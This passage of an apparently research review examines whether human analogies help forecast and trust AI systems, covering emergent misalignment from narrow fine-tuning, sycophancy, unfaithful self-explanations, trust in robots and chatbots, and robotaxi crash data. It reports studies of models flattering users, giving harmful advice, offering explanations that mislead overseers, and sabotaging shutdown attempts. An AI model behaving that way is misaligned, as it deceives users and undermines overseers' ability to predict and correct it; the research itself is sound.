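Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, the forecast for a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of questions on the trained topic would be about 31% on the new topic. For a model at 84%, the forecast would be 54%.

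Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on models they hadn't used to fit the line by leaving out one model at a time. In the median case, the line accounted for 94% of the variation in the left-out model's sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in its unsafe answers. Sycophancy spread almost completely, so a model that flattered users about legal questions flattered them about as much on other topics. An observer who thought of the model as a sycophantic character would have forecast its behavior well. Unsafe advice spread less, and how far it spread depended on which layers of the network the researchers trained. It usually spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. The Assistant's personality would give an observer no reason to expect that difference.

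### Acting badly and learning to act badly

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model given narrow training behaves like a model told to play a villain, and concluded in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it doesn't. The two should behave alike if narrow training turns a model into a villain. Before training a model, they recorded its internal activity in response to the training prompts and to 822 questions from ordinary chatbot users. They then measured how far each question lay from the average of the training prompts. After training, questions closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

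This correlation exaggerates how well the method predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the network's best-performing layer. Still, it points to a pattern that a general change of character wouldn't explain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activity recorded before narrow training could predict alignment scores afterward.

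Across four models told to act evil, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, but it varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo and strongly positive in Gemma. Olmo's correlation was similar (−0.65) when researchers instead trained it on insecure code. The experiment therefore counts against the simplest version of the character account more clearly in some models than in others.

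The form of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code without changing its content, the model trained on it was much less misaligned. A person who gives malicious advice would presumably be just as malicious in either format. Li and colleagues also found that models' internal changes depended on the training data. In a model trained on bad medical advice, suppressing the pattern of activity associated with that advice reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Suppressing a pattern taken from a model trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%.

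A defender of the character account could reply that bad doctors and bad programmers are different characters. Marks and colleagues do say that a flawed answer is evidence for several kinds of people, including sarcastic and malicious ones. This reply fits the results, but the forecaster then has the harder job of working out which bad character the data will produce.

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a more detailed version, in which a shared default persona influences the model in every context and local personas appear only in particular ones. Training that changes the default persona should affect behavior widely, while training that changes a local persona should affect behavior only in that persona's contexts. They tested this on 120 trained models. Among those based on Qwen3-4B, a behavior stayed more confined to its training context when the training persona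 was more similar to the default (a correlation of 0.72). A forecaster could easily have guessed the opposite, since training a persona close to the default might seem likely to change the default too. Such relationships may also have to be measured again for each model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found that the effects of telling a model to answer as a certain kind of person "can be predictable without being portable".

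### Predicting a model from its own explanations

An observer can ask people for their reasons and use those reasons to predict what they will do next. Language models also give reasons, but they learned to do so from text in which people explain themselves, so their reasons can sound right regardless of what produced their answers.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed testing whether a model's explanation of an answer helps people predict its answers to variations of the question. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. An explanation's precision is how often such expectations are correct. The explanations they tested, including GPT-4's, often led to wrong expectations, and those that people found more plausible were not more precise. Training a model to give explanations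 that people like could therefore make it more convincing without making it more predictable.

Newer results are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether two patients who differ in one or two details have heart disease. Other AI models saw the answer to one question and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated

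gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so if explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.30. Gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. An outsider's account of the same answer might sound just as sensible, so the extra benefit suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

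However, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds like something a thoughtful person might say, but an overseer who accepted it would have confidently predicted the wrong choice in the second case.

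Explanations also help people predict models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a "robot" answer a yes-or-no question and guessed its answer to a related one. They guessed more accurately when they could read its explanation. AI judges improved as well, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which was already more accurate without explanations. Long step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a short justification written after the answer. Overseers may therefore get most of the benefit without reading everything a model writes, at least for simple questions like these.

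### The dispute over human analogies

Critics worry that describing models in human terms leads researchers to see motives that aren't there. Some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looks like self-preservation. Gupta and colleagues point to a later investigation that traced much of this behavior to unclear instructions and a drive to finish the task. The distinction matters for forecasting because a model that wanted to survive would keep resisting after someone clarified the instructions, while a confused model would stop.

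Gupta and colleagues want researchers to separate three kinds of claim: that a behavior occurs, that it has harmful effects, and that a particular cause produces it. They accept that weak evidence can justify precautions when the possible harm is great, and that words such as "deception" help people communicate risks quickly. But they argue that researchers can act on uncertain evidence without describing it as settled, and can use such words if each study defines them. Someone forecasting a model's behavior would then treat a motive as a hypothesis and test it in a situation where rival explanations predict different behavior.

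In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue that human analogies also limit what researchers try. Their examples include assuming that models must reason in natural language and that tests designed for people are suitable for machines. They acknowledge that the analogies are often useful. The distance measure in emergent misalignment supports their case because it predicts behavior without referring to character. But the best forecaster in Chen and colleagues' test used a rating inspired by personas, so researchers who dropped the analogy entirely might have missed it.

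In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend describing each capacity separately, based on what a system has demonstrated. They argue that fluent language makes people assume a whole human mind even when the evidence supports only part of one. Marks and colleagues try to avoid this by applying psychology only to the Assistant. But a character still has many traits, and how useful it is for forecasting depends on whether those traits occur together in the machine as they do in people.

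Researchers have tested belief separately from other capacities. Earlier studies had found that models' actions could contradict their stated beliefs, for example when a model calls an event 60% likely but turns down a bet at favorable odds. The statistical procedure in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which predicted the more capable models best, represented a model's belief about each case as a single number. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and guessing the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the stated probability was a fairly good measure of that number.

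An overseer might therefore learn a lot by asking a capable model how likely it thinks something is. But the models' beliefs changed as they reasoned, so an answer from the start of a task may be out of date by the time the model acts. The models in the experiment also had no obvious reason to hide their beliefs, and an overseer most needs honest answers from a model that has such a reason.

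## Whether humanlike design produces misplaced trust

An overseer's trust in a model also affects whether she accepts its answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people rely too heavily on humanlike agents, and in many experiments people have given higher trust ratings to machines with a name, a voice or a face. But higher ratings don't show that the trust is misplaced, because people who were too wary of a reliable machine are better off trusting it more.

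### Reliance on right and wrong advice

To detect misplaced trust, researchers have to record what people do both when the agent is right and when it is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong answers from an AI and underreliance as rejecting right ones. Reducing one can increase the other, so knowing only how often people follow an agent isn't enough to judge whether a new design helped them.

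Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users can accept each answer or choose the opposite. The designers then add a voice or a face without changing the answers.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 | 72 |
| With a voice | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 | 80 |
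| With a face | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 | 64 |

Adding either the voice or the face makes users accept eight more answers. All eight are right with the voice but wrong with the face, so the face reduces the number of the program's errors that users catch from twelve to four. Users might still give both versions the same score on a trust questionnaire.

The number of correct decisions can also be misleading. Someone who accepted every answer would make 80 correct decisions, as many as people who used the version with a voice, but would catch no errors.

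*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the two kinds of reliance separately, for AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. Signal detection theory offers a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong:

sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(share of right advice followed) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong advice followed)

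A sensitivity of 0 means people follow wrong advice as often as right advice. Sensitivity is 0.31 for one interface and 0.38 for the other, compared with 0.93 for the plain program in the example. The two interfaces therefore differed mainly in how willing people were to follow advice, right or wrong.

Greater willingness to follow advice can still benefit people. For every 100 pieces of advice, people using the more persuasive interface would follow about seven more right ones and two more wrong ones. They would be better off unless following wrong advice did more than about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which it easily could in medicine. This experiment studied how to present advice based on several kinds of data, not humanlike design, but a humanlike design could have the same effect.

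Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measurements. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which encouraging people to deliberate reduced overreliance, even though they rated the experience less favorably. It also cites a finding that task features can change how much people rely on an AI without changing how much they say they trust it.

### What meta-analyses have measured

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Overall, humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on how people perceived robots, felt about them and behaved toward them. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, which means that a typical person who met the more humanlike robot would give a higher score than about 69% of those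 who met the less humanlike one.

Humanlike features had no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance. They helped consistently only when the robot had a social role. The performance result counts somewhat against the claim that humanlike robots are easier to predict, because people who can anticipate a robot should often work better with it. However, task performance depends on many other things, and the humanlike features studied may not have been the ones that help people anticipate a robot.

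Most of the studies measured how people perceived robots. A meta-analysis that counts greater trust as a positive effect does so whether or not the robot deserved that trust, so these results can't show that humanlike design leads people to follow a robot when it is wrong.

*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied whether customers intend to use physical robots and chatbots. That intention doesn't by itself show misplaced trust, because customers can be happy to use a chatbot and still check what it tells them.

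### A car called Iris

In one of the best-known experiments on humanlike design and trust, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (*The Mind in the Machine*, 2014) assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to an ordinary car, a car that could control its own steering and speed, or the same automated car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. An experimenter read nearly the same script to people in the unnamed automated car. During the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car, in a crash the researchers had made practically impossible to avoid.

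For trust, calmness and blame in this table, 0 is roughly the average across all participants:

| Measure | Ordinary car | Automated car | Iris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanlike mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

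People did not report significantly more trust in Iris than in the unnamed automated car (p = 0.14), although Waytz and colleagues conclude that the name and voice increased trust. People were clearly calmer with Iris, on a measure that combined the change in their heart rates with how startled they looked to students who watched the videos. The researchers treat this calmness as behavioral trust, which is generous, because a pleasant voice might relax people without changing what they expect the car to do.

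The questions about the car's mind also make it hard to tell why people trusted it. People rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. Anyone who thought the car drove well would probably rate it highly on these abilities, whether or not it seemed human.

The time people spent looking away is a more direct sign of how closely they supervised the car, and the name and voice made no difference to it. People hardly looked away from either automated car, but each drive lasted only about six minutes, and they might have become less watchful on a longer trip.

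The automated cars drove competently, so trusting them was reasonable. People who blamed Iris less for the crash also judged more accurately, since the other driver had caused it. Showing misplaced trust would have required having both automated cars make the same mistake, such as drifting out of their lane, and measuring how soon people took over.

### A robot that cheats

A humanlike body doesn't always make people rate a robot as more trustworthy. In Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati's *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy* (2016), people played tic-tac-toe against Baxter, a large industrial robot. Some saw its head, torso and both arms, while for others a curtain hid everything but one arm. The arm moved either in a smooth arc, much as a person's would, or in short steps at right angles.

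Neither the robot's body nor its movement significantly changed how trustworthy people found it. Smooth movement did make it more likable, raising the average rating from 3.73 to 4.88 on a seven-point scale. But people found the robot most unpleasant when it had a full body and moved smoothly.

Whether Baxter cheated made a much clearer difference to how trustworthy people rated it. In all four versions, Baxter cheated once by putting its tile on top of the player's. A separate group played against a one-armed version that moved in steps and never cheated. They rated its trustworthiness at 4.50, compared with 2.32 for the same version when it cheated.

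The cheating also makes the result for body and movement less informative, because it may have lowered trust so far that neither could affect it. The comparison included only 34 people, so it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about one standard deviation. Players also never had to decide whether to follow the robot's advice.

### Following a robot through smoke

People can trust a robot too much even if it barely resembles a person. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 people to a conference room, which it did poorly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. All 26 people followed the robot when it pointed toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

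Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study of whether 42 volunteers would follow a robot in an emergency. The robot was brightly colored and had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Its most humanlike feature was a pair of white "arms" that it used as pointers. Several volunteers saw the robot stop and heard from an experimenter that it had broken down, but they followed it anyway. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

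Following the robot to the back exit wasn't clearly a mistake, because the hallway was full of smoke and the robot was pointing toward a real exit. Some people may also have suspected that the emergency was part of the experiment. The dark room is better evidence of misplaced trust, because people could see that it was a bad way out.

Robinette and colleagues suspect that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The sign on the robot, the smoke and the alarm could also have increased people's reliance on it. The researchers did not compare the robot with a more humanlike one or with an illuminated arrow, so it is unknown whether a humanlike face would have made the problem worse or made no difference.

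### Voices and pronouns in chatbots

Researchers can change how a chatbot presents itself while keeping its answers identical. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice. The chatbot introduced its answers as what either "I" or "the system" had found.

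People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the chatbot as more humanlike, but by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. The voice didn't change how trustworthy they rated the chatbot overall, and it had no general effect on whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. Checking matters most for oversight, so this result is reassuring, although people may not do what they say.

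The pronoun "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but it made career advice seem less accurate and riskier. Removing the pronoun to prevent excessive trust could therefore increase trust in career advice.

Neither the voice nor the pronoun changed how trustworthy people rated the chatbot. People who found it more humanlike also tended to rate it as more trustworthy, but this correlation alone doesn't show that humanlike design increases trust. Some people may give high ratings to everything. The scale for humanlikeness also included competence, which people would naturally associate with trustworthiness.

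In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), Cohn, Cooper and colleagues tested the same voice and pronoun features across four generations of adults. According to Google Research's summary, the voice made the model seem more accurate and humanlike, with no sign that its effect differed between generations. The pronoun again had no general effect.

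Culture seems to matter more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025) found that making a chatbot more humanlike made it seem more human in every country sampled, but a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. Results from American participants may therefore be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would respond.

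A chatbot can also earn trust without seeming more human. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and cognitive empathy (the ability to understand another person's state of mind) predicted both trust and how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Competence predicted trust but not humanlikeness. People could therefore still trust a chatbot too much, even with its warmth removed, if it sounded competent when it was wrong.

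Fluent answers can lead to misplaced trust. *The Decision to Verify* describes research in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

### Attributed minds and advice-taking

People may think a chatbot has a mind even if its designers haven't given it a name or a face. Freire and colleagues suggest that knowing it is a computer program may not prevent this.

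In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect what people do. They asked 410 American adults how far they thought ChatGPT was conscious and capable of various mental states. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people in an earlier study and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

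People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. But they did not follow its advice more often. That correlation was −0.10, with strong evidence against a positive relationship. Researchers therefore can't assume that a result on one measure of trust will hold on another. The measures also differed in the car experiment, where people were calmer with Iris but did not report significantly more trust.

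People who thought ChatGPT had more intelligence, including memory and reasoning, took its advice more often. Those who thought it more capable of feelings such as happiness and fear took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as more volatile or unpredictable, though the experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, making a machine seem to have feelings could make it seem less predictable, contrary to what its designers intend.

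The paper also doesn't report how often participants followed right and wrong advice, but its averages allow an estimate. Each question had two possible answers, so when the advice conflicted with a participant's choice, one of them was right. Participants and the advice were about equally accurate overall, so the advice must have been right in about half of these conflicts. Participants changed their answer in 58% of these conflicts, and their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. This implies that they switched roughly 60% of the time when the advice was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong.

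Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad, which is not surprising if they didn't know the countries' populations. This doesn't prove their trust was misplaced, since they had reason to expect the real ChatGPT to know more about countries than they did. But they didn't become more cautious during the task, and those who happened to receive better advice were no more willing to take it.

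Colombatto and colleagues did not change how humanlike ChatGPT seemed, so their study can't show what would happen if a developer did. They cite two earlier experiments that are more directly relevant. Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp found that human likeness affected people's reported trust more than their behavior, which depended more on whether the advice was accurate. Ewart de Visser and colleagues found that people were slower to lose trust in humanlike agents after seeing them make mistakes. The second result supports the critics' concern more strongly, because an overseer who is slow to lose trust in a failing agent may keep accepting its work for too long.

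### Forecasting and trusting in the same people

None of these experiments with cars, robots and chatbots tested how well people could predict the agent's behavior. Schuff and colleagues measured both prediction and trust, but the restaurant-review program they studied wasn't humanlike. After adjusting for other measures, they found that people who trusted the program more tended to predict it less accurately.

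The strongest evidence that humanlike design can cause misplaced reliance is still Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, in which more people overused the AI when it appeared as "Morgan" than as a "black box".

A direct test would show people the same outputs from a humanlike and a plain agent. Before each output, they would estimate the chance that it would be wrong, and afterward decide whether to accept or check it. Researchers could then see whether the humanlike version improved people's forecasts, made them accept more wrong outputs, or both.

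Such a test would need many participants if failures were as rare as they often are in practice. Suppose people catch 40% of failures with the plain agent and 30% with the humanlike one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 350 failures with each version. If each person reviewed 100 outputs and the agent failed once in every 100, they would need about 700 people and 70,000 outputs in total.

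## What automated vehicles on public roads show

Rare failures are hard to study in a laboratory, but automated cars drive far enough to produce many of them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Other road users are bystanders. A driver behind a robotaxi, for example, can't tell it what to do but has to guess when it will brake. With driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, the person behind the wheel is an overseer, who has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake.

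### Hits from behind

If an automated car brakes where a person would keep going, the driver behind may react too late. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who realizes half a second later that the car ahead is stopping travels almost seven meters farther before braking. The rate at which other drivers hit a car from behind is therefore a rough measure of how well they predict it.

Rear-end collisions made up about 59% of the 322 automated-vehicle crashes in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025). But a large share need not mean a high rate, because automated cars have fewer crashes of other kinds. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, calculated rates per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, leaving out freeways:

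| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| The car hits the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

The first two rows cover only two-vehicle crashes. Hits from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers', though Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often per mile. However, the first row includes only 13 Waymo crashes, and its interval just reaches 1, so other drivers may hit Waymo's cars about as often as they hit each other's.

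Waymo's own figures through June 2026 leave the same doubt. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone, 48% fewer than the roughly 169 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The reduction for crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96%. Since one car in a two-car rear-end crash is hit from behind, human drivers in Waymo's place would have been hit from behind in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. If Waymo's 88 crashes split the way crashes did in Teoh and colleagues' data, other drivers hit its cars from behind about 76 times, not much below 85.

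Even that small advantage depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, but human drivers don't report many of theirs to the police, so the company assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the expected number of hits from behind would be about 57, and Waymo's cars would seem to get hit more often than cars driven by people.

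Teoh and colleagues handled the reporting problem differently. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and kept the 22% that they thought a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The method is sensible but relies on judgment and on the companies' own descriptions.

Differences in driving conditions are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Dense city traffic puts more cars close behind a robotaxi, but low speeds make a collision less likely to cause damage worth reporting, so the bias could be in either direction.

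These data show most clearly that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. That shows how well the cars anticipate and respond to other drivers, which is different from how well other drivers anticipate them. The same distinction applies to the agents that learned to predict people in the cooking games.

### Whether the cars brake where people would not

Crash records rarely show why the car in front stopped. Drivers usually blame whoever was behind, so a finding of fault doesn't show whether the braking was surprising. Teoh and colleagues tried to judge which vehicle contributed most to each crash. Among 53 front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle hit the vehicle ahead in three but was possibly or definitely the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, it may have caused a collision without running into anyone. It could have done this by braking abruptly, stopping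 in a traffic lane or cutting in front of another car.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of this problem in crashes from all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. Jang notes that abrupt braking could explain part of this imbalance. In some other types of crash, automated cars were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven cars, but in rear-end crashes they were stationary 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. Jang concludes that the data don't show an effect of abrupt braking.

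This is a weak test. A driver who brakes hard for no good reason may still be moving when the car behind hits them, so abrupt braking could lower the share of stationary cars. It could also raise that share. In the 322 crashes described above, the lead vehicle had stopped in 105 and was slowing down in only 35, but some of the stopped cars may have stopped just before impact, in a place where no person would have.

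Some evidence comes from cars that either a person or software can drive. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites an analysis that found automated vehicles more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than in conventional mode. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of how the car is driven, because the car looks the same in both modes. But test drivers choose when to take over, perhaps because traffic has become difficult, so the two modes aren't used in the same situations.

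Some automated cars seem to brake when a person wouldn't. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was investigating complaints that Teslas brake suddenly for no reason, according to Fortune's *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (2023). To find out how much such braking contributes to crashes, researchers could use a model of human driving to estimate, from the last few seconds before each collision, how likely a person was to brake there. If following drivers expect human behavior, rear-end collisions should cluster where the model gave braking a low probability. Crash reports contain too little detail for this, but the companies' sensor recordings should contain enough.

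### Waymo's more assertive driving

The comparisons by Teoh and colleagues and by Jang both end in 2024, when Waymo's cars still had a reputation for extreme caution. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars that began to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crosswalk, as many human drivers do despite the rules. By December, the Wall Street Journal was reporting illegal U-turns and fast starts at green lights (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*).

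Waymo's managers gave two reasons for the change. Chris Ludwick said the company needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in busy San Francisco because overly passive ones disrupt traffic, according to an extract that Human Progress published under the same title as Bindley's article. David Margines said that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable" in Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco*.

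Margines may be right, but he was describing the company's reasoning and didn't cite a measurement of what other drivers expected. Assertive driving could also help because a car that moves off promptly shows early on who will go first, which has little to do with resembling people. The best encounters between people in the road-crossing game also made this clear early, and an agent with explicit rules could do the same. A robotaxi might get the same benefit by committing early in a way that no human driver would.

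People had also spent years getting used to the cautious cars. A pedestrian who had learned that a Waymo would wait until she reached the curb could be surprised when it started moving sooner, even if she would have expected that from a human driver. One person's driving habits usually change slowly, but a company can change how a whole fleet drives with a software update, and other road users have to learn the new behavior without being told about the change.

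An automated vehicle that drives like a taxi driver can also surprise people who know how others drive on a particular road. Bindley describes two Waymos changing lanes together in a San Francisco tunnel. Sophia Yen, who was driving behind them, said she had "never seen anyone switch lanes in that tunnel".

Comparing the same streets before and after the update would be the best available test of Margines's claim, but Waymo's published totals combine the two periods. More than 80% of its driverless miles came after 2024, but its service also spread to new areas, so a simple comparison of early and late crash rates would mix the change in driving style with changes in where the cars drove. Even a careful comparison would test the whole update, including any improvements in how the cars detect and anticipate traffic.

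### Breaking the rules that people break

A car that copies people's ordinary driving may also copy their violations. The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo cars made illegal U-turns. According to EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*, the newspaper also documented "California stops", in which a car slows at a stop sign without stopping completely. Waymo says it still programs its cars to obey traffic law, but that they should use common sense.

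A more serious violation led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo attributed the problem to software, finished installing a fix on November 17 and filed a recall in December. A year later, NHTSA opened a further review of 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

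These violations came to light in the same year as the more assertive driving, but the two may be unrelated. The cars could have passed the buses because they failed to recognize the stop arm or misjudged what the law required, and neither mistake would have to come from copying people. The fleet was also growing quickly, so the number of violations could rise even if each car became less likely to commit one.

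Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes an earlier case, rolling stops, and covers 53,822 cars with a test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Starting in October 2020, this software could take a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without fully stopping. It did this only if the owner had enabled the feature, visibility was good, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car stopped completely. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the feature. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

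Engineers deliberately programmed this behavior, rather than a network learning it from recordings. It also followed stricter conditions than most people do when they roll through stop signs. An owner who knew the conditions could have predicted it well, but other road users couldn't tell whether a particular Tesla had the feature switched on.

Tesla later replaced much of its hand-written driving code with neural networks that it trains on video of human drivers. Such a system could learn to make rolling stops without anyone programming them, because behavioral cloning copies illegal actions as readily as legal ones. Engineers can remove violations from the training data or add a rule against them. If they succeed, the car will be safer for pedestrians who expect it to obey the law, but its full stops may surprise a driver behind who expects it to keep rolling.

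### Supervising a car that drives like a person

Drivers who supervise Tesla's software have sometimes failed to step in before obvious collisions. Fortune reported that, by early 2023, at least 14 Teslas had hit emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. NHTSA had sent investigators to 35 Tesla crashes in which it suspected automated systems were in use, and 19 people had died in those crashes.

Projection could explain part of this. A parked fire truck with flashing lights is easy for a person to see, so a driver who assumes the car can easily detect whatever she can would not expect it to fail there. People made this kind of mistake about ChatGPT's ability to solve simple mathematics problems. But a driver looking at a phone would also have failed to brake, whatever she believed about the car.

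When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it concluded that drivers expected more of the system than it could do and that Tesla's checks on their attention were too weak. This is evidence of misplaced trust in a car that could steer and keep its distance on its own. But it doesn't show that drivers trusted the car because it drove like a human, since the investigation didn't compare Autopilot with an equally reliable system that drove less like one.

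Smooth driving might make a supervisor's job harder by removing warnings. If a car wobbles in its lane when it has trouble detecting the markings, the driver can take over before it leaves the lane, but a car that steers smoothly until it fails gives her no such warning. As with robot arms, a familiar style could also make odd movements easier to notice. Whether smooth driving helps or hinders the supervisor therefore depends largely on whether the car's motion changes when it is in difficulty, and designers could make it change deliberately.

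Long exposure makes the problem worse. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its owner commutes 30 miles a day. On average, she will drive for about a month before the first mistake, and by then she may have stopped watching closely. The simulator drives with the car called Iris were too short to show this.

The test suggested earlier for robot arms, which compares humanlike motion with equally smooth nonhuman motion, would also work for cars. People would need to supervise the cars for several weeks on a closed course while researchers recorded where the people looked and how soon they took over.

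### A car that drives like its owner

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people usually preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. They liked the style they thought was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. If a designer tried to avoid surprises by matching a car to its owner's actual driving, the owner might therefore not like the result.

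Later work supports this. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people had trouble telling driving styles apart and misidentified their own, which they generally rated lower than a more passive style. *MAVERIC* (2023), which describes a way to adjust a car's driving style relative to its user's, cites an experiment in which defensive driving received higher trust scores.

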